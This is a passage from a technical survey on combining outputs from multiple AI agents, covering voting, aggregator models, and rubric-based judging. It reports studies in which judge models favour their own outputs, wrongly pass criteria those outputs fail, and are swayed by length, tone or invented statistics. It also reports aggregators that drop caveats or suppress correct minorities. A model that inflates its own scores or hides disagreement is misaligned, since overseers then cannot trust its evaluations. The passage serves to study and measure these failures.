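where ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for one voter.

Self-consistency gained 18 points from repeated samples of one model, probably because of the task. Samples that get a mathematics problem wrong can make different mistakes and reach different numbers, whereas wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same question are always identical.

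Chen found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). On a set of 79 graduate science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the questions were multiple choice, but every model failed on 10 of them when the options were removed. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore understate how often agents fail together on open questions, although a panel of models graded the open answers and could have made mistakes.

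### What different models buy

Adding a different model helps only if it is accurate enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of 305 multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that voting does not help because the models share errors, but the group also included models that scored below 60%. The average model scored about 75%, so voting was much better than picking a model at random but worse than knowing which one was best.

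Chen found a similar loss across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On harder questions, the majority scored 10 points below the group's best member on average, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since Chen picked each group's best member using the same questions.

Combining different models did help when they were about equally accurate. Three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on hard multiple-choice questions. The advantage on competition mathematics was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. *SLMJury* (2026) found almost no benefit from using a panel of small models as judges. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge.

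### What different prompts and sources buy

Asking one model to approach a problem in different ways costs less than adding another model. Nitarach tried this on 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts per problem and a confidence-weighted vote to choose the answer. Some attempts started with small cases, some worked backwards from the answer, and some first classified the problem.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
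|---|---|
| The same prompt eight times | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, three alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, five alternative | 40 |
| Two of each of four kinds | 38 |

The repeated baseline varied by 1.7 problems (one standard deviation), so none of the differences means much. Nitarach describes the varied prompts as harmful, but these scores show only that the prompts brought no clear gain. Using a stronger model made a larger difference. With eight attempts each, the larger of two models from the same developer solved about eight more problems than the smaller one.

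Giving agents different sources is promising in theory, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. In the nine-vote model, the vote's 11.57% error rate assumes that one shared failure affects all nine agents. If three groups of three used separate sources, each with an independent 10% chance of failure, the vote's error rate would fall to 8.9%. With nine separate sources, it would be 5.7%. Each agent would still be wrong 26% of the time, so the whole improvement would come from agents failing together less often. Real sources often copy each other, which would make the gain smaller.

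### Choosing how many votes to require

When agents vote on whether to accept a candidate, a simple majority is only one possible rule. Suppose five agents vote independently, and each approves 80% of correct candidates and 25% of wrong ones.

| Approvals required | Correct candidates rejected | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | 76.3% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% |
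| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% |

Li and Hai choose the rule that minimises

false reject rate + κ × false accept rate

where κ is the total cost at stake in wrong candidates divided by that in correct ones. More precisely, it is the share of wrong candidates times the cost of accepting one, divided by the share of correct candidates times the cost of rejecting one. If correct and wrong candidates are equally common and both mistakes cost the same, κ is 1 and three approvals are best. If a false accept costs four times as much, κ is 4 and the best rule requires four.

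Strict rules give less protection when agents' errors are correlated, because agents that share an error approve the same wrong candidate. In Li and Hai's tests on held-out questions, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by cost reduced the loss to 52.50, and also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the benefit was therefore available without estimating correlations, although a developer still needs each agent's false accept and false reject rates.

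### Examining where reasoning diverges

A vote on final answers ignores the reasoning behind them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built AgentAuditor to look for the point at which the agents' reasoning separates. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits each agent's written reasoning into short steps.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. Steps with similar meanings share a position, and a sufficiently different step starts a new branch.
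3. At each fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared reasoning before the fork and the next few steps on each branch. It looks for errors in facts or logic, ignored conditions and unsupported assumptions, and chooses a branch.
4. The process continues along the chosen branch until it reaches an answer. The system can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, the agents worked on a word problem about pizza. One branch mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another added a person called Kate who was not in the problem. The auditor rejected both and chose the correct minority answer.

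Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks with known right and wrong branches, including some where the wrong branch had more support. They tested it with three agents on four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. It beat majority voting on the same candidates by an average of about 3.2 points.

On GSM8K, the auditor recovered 65.35% of the cases in which the majority was wrong but a minority was right. It also kept 97.28% of the correct majority answers and so lost nearly 3% of them. At those rates, auditing improves accuracy only if there is more than about one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities.

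The agents ran on small models with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The benefit shrank as the models improved, and was between 0.4 and 0.7 points on GSM8K with the strongest one tested. Auditing used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read the complete reasoning. Counting votes needs no model. By default, the auditor comes from the same model family as the agents, so it may accept the false assumption that misled them.

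## Having a model write one answer from many

When several agents write long reports, an aggregator model can combine their findings in a new one. Voting cannot do this because no two reports are identical, and choosing one report loses whatever only the others found. Suppose three agents each write a report on a new drug. One covers the trial results well, one finds a safety warning, and one compares prices. The aggregator can write a fourth report that includes the trial results, the warning, and the price comparison.

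### What the aggregator reads

In the simplest design, a program puts the task and every candidate into one prompt, and a model writes a single result. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) warn the model that all the solutions may be wrong, and ask it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. This design takes only one model call, but the model can't check the candidates against the pages the agents read, so an invented figure in a confident report looks the same as a real one.

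In a second design, a model summarises each trajectory, including the main evidence, and an aggregator then writes the answer from the summaries. With eight trajectories, this takes nine model calls, and the aggregator can't recover anything a summary left out.

Eight full trajectories would not fit in the aggregator's context. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7-Flash's averaged about 65,000 tokens each, so eight come to about 520,000, four times the limit in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Their system AggAgent, published from Princeton University in April 2026, keeps the trajectories outside the context and gives the aggregator four tools:

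| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `get_solution` | Returns the final output of one trajectory, or of all of them |
| `search_trajectory` | Finds the steps in one trajectory that best match a phrase, if necessary only among tool results |
| `get_segment` | Returns up to five consecutive steps in full |
| `finish` | Submits the new answer, with a separate explanation of how the aggregator reached it |

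AggAgent starts with the length and tool use of each trajectory. It reads the final outputs, notes where they disagree, searches the trajectories for the disputed claims and reads the steps around them. Its instructions tell it to trust what a tool returned over what an agent wrote about it, and to judge an answer by its evidence rather than by how many trajectories reached it. If six agents say that a company began in 1998, but the only one that opened the company register found 1996, AggAgent should prefer 1996. It cannot search the web itself, so it depends on what the agents found.

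### Comparing the three designs

Lee and colleagues tested the designs on six benchmarks with models from the GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 families. Each model made eight attempts per task and then aggregated its own attempts. The table gives GLM-4.7-Flash's scores on four of the benchmarks. BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA require short answers or lists. HealthBench-Hard (medical questions) and ResearchRubrics (open research tasks) require long responses, which a judge scores against written criteria.

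| Method | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (Pass@1) | 27.4 | 32.4 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.7 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| Synthesis from final outputs | 53.3 | 46.0 | 15.7 | 36.8 |
| Synthesis from summaries | 55.3 | 47.3 | 7.4 | 31.7 |
| AggAgent | 56.0 | 49.3 | 28.0 | 45.3 |
| Best of the eight, chosen by score (Pass@8) | 58.7 | 64.0 | 40.9 | 49.8 |

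On BrowseComp, most of the gain over voting came from having a model read the final outputs. AggAgent answered only four more of the 150 questions than synthesis from final outputs did, and one more than synthesis from summaries. Its clearest advantage was on long reports.

Summaries can help with search questions because they show the aggregator some of the evidence behind each answer. But the benefit was small, and it disappeared with MiniMax-M2.5 on both BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. For long reports, the aggregator had to write a full report from summaries that left out the detail that earns credit under the criteria. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the resulting reports scored lower than a single attempt on both benchmarks.

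Summaries were also the most expensive design. Averaged over models and benchmarks, final-output synthesis added 3.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, AggAgent added 5.7% and summaries added 41%. Summarising means reading every trajectory in full, while AggAgent reads only parts. For GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, the eight attempts cost about 38 cents per question. AggAgent added about half a cent and 32 seconds, while summaries added about 5 cents and 139 seconds.

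AggAgent's repeated searching contributed part of the gain. When a program retrieved relevant passages from the trajectories once and gave them to an ordinary aggregator, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 44.5 at best across the six benchmarks, compared with 47.9 with AggAgent. Hiding the agents' written reasoning from AggAgent lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score by 2.8 points and MiniMax-M2.5's by almost nothing, so a system that stores only final outputs and tool results could still use this method.

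Lee and colleagues examined 19 expert-level academic questions that AggAgent got wrong even though at least one MiniMax-M2.5 attempt was right. In 13 of them, AggAgent had retrieved the right information but then misread or ignored it.

For short answers, choosing an existing answer may be enough. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) argue that if one candidate is already correct, writing a new answer only adds another chance of error. Their small trained model links trajectories that found the same passages, scores each one and returns an existing answer. On two sets of attempts at 3,125 questions, it scored 45.2% and 49.2%, against 43.9% and 48.0% for the best aggregator that wrote its own answer, and it processed questions at least ten times as fast. The comparison somewhat favours TRACE because it was trained for this kind of question. The scoring also required an exact match, so a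 correct answer in unexpected wording counted as wrong.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version of AggAgent that had to return one existing candidate. It was competitive on some search benchmarks but much worse on long reports, where different drafts were good in different places.

### When synthesis beats every candidate

Suppose the question is which winner of a certain prize studied at a certain university. One agent finds the list of winners and guesses the wrong name from it. Another finds a list of the university's graduates and guesses a different wrong name. If only one name is on both lists, an aggregator that reads the two trajectories can give the right answer, although neither agent did.

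Lee and colleagues found examples of this, but they are rare enough that Pass@8 is usually still higher. In the exception mentioned earlier, AggAgent used MiniMax-M2.5 to combine GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts on BrowseComp-Plus and got 109 of 150 questions right (72.67%), compared with a Pass@8 of 108 (72.00%). When GLM-4.7-Flash combined its own attempts, it got 107 right.

The stronger aggregator raised AggAgent's average over the six benchmarks from 47.9 to 48.6, but it did slightly worse than GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp. Using a better model for this step is inexpensive, but these results don't suggest that it makes up for weak attempts.

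For long reports, AggAgent's result scored well above a typical draft but below the best of the eight. The scores are imperfect, so the highest of the eight is partly luck, and the real gap between AggAgent's result and the best draft is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

### Passing caches instead of text

An aggregator normally has to process each agent's output as new text, even if the same model just wrote it. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache and uses them to produce the next token. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Parallel-Synthesis, which gives these caches directly to the aggregator.

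The caches come from separate runs, so their token positions don't fit together. Parallel-Synthesis first renumbers the positions so that every agent's output starts at the same point, as if the outputs were alternative continuations of one text. A small trained network then adjusts the stored values. The aggregator needs extra training to read several caches at once, and all the agents must use the same underlying model.

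In tests with the model Qwen3-14B, Parallel-Synthesis started writing 2.5 to 11 times sooner than an aggregator that read text, and matched or beat that aggregator's accuracy on seven of nine datasets. Liu and colleagues also state that it beat majority voting on eight of the nine, but they did not run voting on one dataset, in which agents divide up the diagnosis of a database fault, and their tables show seven wins on the other eight. The aggregator that read text beat voting on the same seven datasets, which suggests the advantage comes from synthesis in general and not from the caches. Voting was also at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and most tests used only three agents.

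They also varied what the aggregator received on 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. The aggregator that read text solved 24 tasks when given the agents' final outputs, 26 when given their full trajectories, and 22 when given everything the agents had written along the way without the tool results. These differences are small, but they fit Lee and colleagues' finding that tool results are more useful than the agents' reasoning about them.

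### Training a model to aggregate

Lee and colleagues tested only ordinary models following instructions as aggregators. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small model to combine solutions, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for each output. Their model, AggLM, read eight solutions to a mathematics problem, wrote its own, and received a reward only if its final answer was right. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2025 American competition, averaged over repeated runs.

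| Method | Solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35.7% | 69.3% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Untrained aggregator | 44.9% | 76.7% |
| AggLM | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Pass@8 | 61.4% | 83.5% |

The untrained aggregator did slightly worse than voting. AggLM did better than voting, mostly on problems where the candidates gave many different answers. When most of the candidates agreed, it did about as well as voting.

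The choice of training problems affected the results. Zhao and colleagues called a set of eight solutions hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. Training only on hard sets gave 46.1%, because the model rarely earned a reward. Keeping all the easy sets gave 46.7%, because the model had relatively little practice at choosing a correct answer that wasn't the most common one. Training on half as many easy sets as hard ones gave the 50.0% in the table.

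Other projects train one model both to solve problems and to combine solutions, as described in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). In the second paper, the model also learns to produce solutions that are useful to combine, and it can repeat the aggregation over several rounds.

When work is divided among subagents, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes training the main agent with them and rewarding them according to what their reports contributed. In *Argus*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) address the tendency of parallel searchers to collect the same evidence several times. Their "Navigator" agent assembles complementary evidence from searchers that each work on a sub-question. They report average gains of 5.5 points with one searcher and 12.7 with eight.

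### How a correct minority loses

An aggregator that reads the agents' reasoning can recover a correct answer that most of them missed. In *PoTRE* (2026), a synthesis step with four agents recovered 22% to 41% of the correct answers that a vote would have lost. This range covers only tasks where the vote was wrong, so it excludes any correct majorities that synthesis overturned.

Those losses can be large. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues also compared AgentAuditor with simpler uses of a model. A model acting as a judge recovered the correct answer in only 6.7% of the cases where the minority had it. A model acting as a solver recovered it in 34.65% of those cases, but lost it in about 23% of the cases where the majority was right. At those rates, the solver beats voting only if the minority is right more than about two times for every three times the majority is right. By comparison, *Minority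 Sentinel* (2026) reports that the minority was right in 25.5% of two-to-one splits.

Repetition can sway an aggregator even when it adds no evidence. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) had small models choose between solutions to competition mathematics problems, then showed each model its chosen answer once and the strongest rival twice. The models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their correct ones, a gap of 40.7 points. Simply asking again produced a gap of 32.5 points, so repetition explains only part of the 40.7-point gap.

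Their remedy is to keep one piece of reasoning for each distinct answer and have a model rewrite these pieces in the same plain style. The rewriting maintained or improved accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons. Keeping only one piece per answer hides how many agents gave that answer, which discards useful evidence if the agents worked independently. Their system therefore skips this step and accepts an answer when all the models agree on it.

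### Lost disagreement, caveats and sources

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to look for failures in 14,400 cases handled by six medical multi-agent systems. The final steps suppressed a correct minority in 5.11% of cases and ignored contradictory reasoning in 5.48%. In 28.76%, they relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence. In one case, two specialist agents gave the same reading of a pelvic scan, but the synthesis followed the agent labelled "Radiology", which had given a different answer.

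In another case, three agents chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The synthesis described this as a difference in terminology. A reader would have seen three specialists in agreement, with no sign that at least one had applied the wrong rule.

The rate of suppressed minorities rose from about 4% at the first synthesis to between 17% and 19% in later rounds. Later rounds probably contain more of the difficult cases, so the extra rounds may not be the cause of the increase. The rates are also approximate, because medical experts disagreed with 48 of a sample of 200 failures that the auditing model had flagged.

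Summaries of human opinions have a similar weakness. According to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model tested represented minority views less well than other views when it summarised 1,000 responses.

Caveats and sources can disappear in the same way. A subagent may write that revenue was "about $40 million, according to an unaudited statement", and the synthesis may shorten this to "$40 million", leaving out the source and the reason to doubt the figure.

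Under its prompt for long reports, AggAgent must resolve contradictions instead of hedging, and must never mention the candidates. This makes the report read better, but the user can't see that the agents disagreed. The explanation AggAgent submits through `finish` covers how it resolved conflicts, so a system could show it to the user or a reviewer.

An aggregator can also add a claim that no subagent made. If one agent reports that a company's sales rose and another reports that it opened a factory, the synthesis may state that the factory caused the rise. The answer about the prizewinner was also absent from every candidate, but it followed from the evidence. It's better to have the aggregator label new claims as inferences and name the findings behind them than to ban such claims, because a ban would remove one of the main benefits of synthesis.

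### A format for subagent reports

The orchestrator can reduce these losses by asking subagents to return a record for each claim, with its evidence, source, confidence and unresolved points. Suppose two subagents investigate how many electric buses an imaginary city operator runs:

| Field | Subagent A | Subagent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The operator runs 120 electric buses | The operator runs 150 electric buses |
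| Evidence | "120 electric buses in service at 31 March 2026" | "The operator's order for 30 more buses takes its electric fleet to 150" |
| Source | Operator's annual report | Manufacturer's press release, 4 August 2026 |
| Confidence | High | Medium |
| Unresolved points | Whether the fleet has grown since March | Whether the 30 new buses have arrived |

If the subagents had returned only the two numbers, the aggregator would have had to guess between them or write "between 120 and 150". With the full records, it can write:

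> The operator had 120 electric buses in service on 31 March 2026. It has ordered 30 more, which would bring the total to 150, but neither source shows whether they have arrived.

The evidence field makes this possible, because the exact wording shows that subagent B claimed more than its source supported. The orchestrator can also see from the unresolved points what to look for next, in this case a record of delivery.

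Confidence deserves less weight. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the agents' stated confidence had almost no relation to quality on the two long-report benchmarks.

If the claims are numbered, the aggregator can list the claim numbers behind each sentence it writes and give a reason for every claim it leaves out. A program can then find sentences with no claim listed and claims omitted without a reason. The program can't determine whether a sentence matches its listed claims, which requires a check against the sources. None of these studies tested this format, so a developer should compare it with ordinary prose reports on tasks with known answers before relying on it.

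## Scoring outputs against a rubric

A judge model can score a long report, which has no answer key or test suite, against a rubric. The rubric replaces "Is this a good report?" with a list of narrower questions. An orchestrator can use the score to decide whether a report is good enough or to choose among several drafts.

### Criteria, weights and penalties

Each criterion should test only one thing. "The report is accurate and names its sources" tests two, so neither "met" nor "not met" is right for an accurate report without sources. It should be two criteria. Criteria should also not overlap, because a report would then lose points twice for one omission.

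The wording of a rubric's criteria affects how closely judges agree with human experts. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while having a model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered it by about 20 points.

Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch, because someone who only reviews a model's draft may not notice what it leaves out. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 draft the criteria and several groups of experts correct them. The 20-point drop came from a model elaborating on finished criteria that nobody then corrected, so it isn't evidence against this second approach.

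Each criterion has a weight. A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight that describes a mistake. The score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Penalties do not enter the denominator, so a bad enough output can score below zero.

Suppose a school asks whether to replace its gas boiler with a heat pump, and two agents each write a report.

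| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the total cost of both systems over 15 years | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the size of the available grant | 3 | Met | Met |
| Estimates how long installation takes | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Wrongly states that the grant is automatic | −4 | Contains the mistake | Does not |
| Score | | (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.40 | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.50 |

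### Mandatory criteria

If the orchestrator went by score alone, it would choose report B, which lacks the cost comparison the school needs most. If the first criterion is mandatory, the orchestrator rejects B regardless of its total score and keeps A. But A misleads the school with a false statement about the grant. If that mistake also disqualifies a report, neither report passes, and the orchestrator can return A to its agent along with the criterion it failed. Removing the false statement would raise A's score to 0.80.

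Heavily penalizing failure on a rubric item is a weaker safeguard than making the item mandatory. *WHBench* (2026), a set of questions on women's health, gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, while a formatting failure loses 1 point. This weighting is meant to stop a dangerous answer from scoring well, but the full range is 150 points, so an answer that failed only that criterion would still score about 93%.

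*ResearchRubrics* labels criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 as mandatory, but its scoring formula treats them like any others. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% can therefore mean either a sound report that lacks polish or one with a dangerous gap. A developer who uses such a rubric to decide whether to accept work needs to check the mandatory criteria separately.

### Judging procedures

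The same rubric can require very different numbers of model calls. The table assumes eight candidate reports and 26 criteria, about the average for a *ResearchRubrics* task.

| Procedure | Model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One call per report, covering all criteria | 8 | An impression of the whole report can influence every verdict |
| One call per criterion and report | 208 | The judge processes each report 26 times |
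| Comparison of every pair, in both orders | 56 | One report wins even if all are unacceptable |
| Knockout comparisons, in both orders | 14 | One wrong verdict can eliminate the best report |
| Two judges | Twice any of the above | The judges may share errors |

Anthropic evaluated its 2025 research system with a judge that had five criteria: factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. It tried several judges for the different components, but a single call that returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail was the most consistent and agreed best with people. Anthropic gave no agreement rates. It said the method worked especially well for questions with a clear answer, such as which three drug companies spend most on research. Human testers also found that early agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over more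 authoritative sources, a problem the automated evaluation had missed.

*LiveResearchBench* has 100 research tasks, such as market analyses and literature reviews. Its scoring procedure depends on what the judge has to assess. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both judge each report, and the benchmark averages their scores.

| Quality | Procedure | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every report | 98.3% |
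| Coverage | Yes-or-no questions written for the task | 100% |
| Consistency | The judge lists contradictions, and each one can lower the score | 82% |
| Presence of citations | The judge lists claims without a source | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Comparison with a fixed baseline report, in both orders | 92.5% |

A sixth measure, whether the cited pages support the claims, needs a judge with web access.

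These percentages are less impressive than they look. For presentation, a human expert answered the questions, read the judges' verdicts and reasons, and then said which judge came closest. The 98.3% is the share of questions on which the expert favoured at least one of the two judges, and for GPT-5 alone the share was 85.0%. For consistency and citations, people checked only the problems the judges had listed, so the figures do not include problems the judges missed.

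Wang and colleagues also had a judge give each quality a single rating from 0 to 10. These ratings agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time. After forming a good overall impression, the judge rarely examined the details.

That finding is compatible with Anthropic's result because the two concern different things. The problem was asking for one broad rating of a long report, not using a single call, since the *LiveResearchBench* judge also receives a whole list of yes-or-no questions in one call. Anthropic's judge had named criteria and, at least in some cases, a known answer to look for. It is reasonable to start with one call that returns a separate verdict and reason for each criterion, and to use more calls only for criteria on which that judge disagrees with people.

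### ResearchRubrics

*ResearchRubrics* has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. All three had a strong scientific or technical background but were not necessarily specialists in the subject of the request.

Sharma and colleagues tested three judges on reports that nine experts had also graded. They took the experts' verdicts as correct and measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when the judge could choose only "met" or "not met", and 0.53 to 0.57 when it could also choose "partially met". Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a third option adds ways to disagree. Still, partial credit made the verdicts harder to reproduce, and it did not change the ranking of the systems.

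| System, 2025 | Score with partial credit | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Nearly half of the failures came from leaving out points that a reader would expect but had not asked for, or from weak synthesis across sources. The systems tested are now old. The 2026 tests of AggAgent used the same benchmark but smaller open models, so their lower scores don't show how well the best current systems would do.

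### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests replies to health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. Every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

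The standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a separate call for each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI collected to check this judge. The judge's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

The physicians themselves disagreed on 22.5% of cases, though usually only two of them graded each case. Their agreement with one another ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as the judge's agreement with them. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict graders did not cause the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable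 difference. Clearer test cases would therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these scores, as corrected on 22 September and adjusted for length:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
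| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is near a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommends the Professional version, which uses questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) independently dropped the original from its index because it distinguished poorly between eight current models.

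Even on the Professional version, an overall score can hide a serious weakness. In the *InclusionMed* tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 61.4 on patient communication, compared with 82.0 for GPT-6 Astra. On safety and ethics, it scored 21.0, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that looked only at the totals would see a moderate difference between the two models and miss the large gap in safety and ethics.

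### Order, length, style and tone

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. In a pairwise comparison, an output's position can affect the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for one position departed from 50% for each of 21 judges. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The favoured position also varies. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on every criterion, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second.

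Newer judges are less affected by the order of the outputs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found almost no effect of position in five language-model judges from 2026. Position may still affect verdicts on long outputs. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, compared with about half for random guessing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict.

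Length bias has been more persistent. All five of the 2026 judges favoured longer answers. When people in the *PRIMEAPE* study called two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Scoring by criterion doesn't remove the problem, because a longer report has more chances to meet each criterion. In *ResearchRubrics*, length and score correlated at about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI systems, though part of the correlation probably reflects useful extra content.

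OpenAI corrects for length by subtracting points from replies longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra before this adjustment, at 58.7 to 56.9, but its replies were about 30% longer. The adjustment reversed their order, putting Astra ahead by 58.3 to 57.0.

Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, so the right verdict was known. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, the preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three of the four versions above. Using several judges reduced the preference but did not eliminate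 it.

Removing the models' names does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8%. If all the candidates come from the judge's own model, self-preference may have little effect on which one wins, but it can still raise a poor one's score above the acceptance threshold.

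The effect of confident wording is harder to measure separately. The closest results in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* are that signs of authority and emotional tone still influenced the 2026 judges. Some changes of tone altered nearly every judge's verdict and others altered almost none, so a second judge would often have made the same mistake. A narrow criterion, such as "gives the date of the cost estimate", leaves less room for tone to affect the score than a broad one, such as "makes a convincing case".

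### Calibrating a judge on human scores

A developer can measure a judge's errors on a sample that people have already scored. At least two people should score each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, because how often they disagree shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. The sample should include plenty of failures and borderline cases, and should come from the same kind of agents that the judge will assess.

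Suppose people and a judge have each given 200 verdicts:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| People: met | 145 | 5 |
| People: not met | 25 | 25 |

The judge agrees with people 85% of the time, and its macro F1 is about 0.77, slightly above the best published figure for *ResearchRubrics*. But it passes half of the criteria that people marked as not met, so it should not be the only check on a mandatory criterion. Overall agreement is high mainly because most criteria are met. The developer therefore needs to know how often the judge passes unmet criteria and how often it fails met ones, preferably for each important criterion.

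The developer should then read the cases where the judge and the people disagree. Some will reveal a vague criterion, others a mistake by the people or a bias in the judge. After rewriting the criteria or the judge's instructions, the developer should measure again on scored examples that weren't used to make the changes. With only 50 unmet criteria, the false accept rate of 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The developer should also measure again after changing the judge or the agents.

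Known error rates can also correct an average. If the judge passes a share s of all criteria, and t and f are the shares of truly met and unmet criteria that it passes, the estimated true share is

(s − f) / (t − f)

Here s = 85%, t = 96.7% and f = 50%, so the corrected share is 75%, the same share that people found. The correction cannot identify which individual verdicts are wrong, so it helps in comparing systems but not in choosing a report.

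### Why the highest score is too high

Each score combines a candidate's quality with the judge's error, so choosing the highest scorer favours candidates the judge overrated as well as good ones. The middle columns of the table show how far the winner exceeds an average candidate if quality and judge error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points.

The last column is a separate calculation. It assumes that 2% of candidates are worthless but contain something, perhaps an invented statistic, that always makes the judge give them the top score.

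| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Winner's lead in quality | Chance that a worthless candidate gets the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 14.9% |
| 50 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 63.6% |

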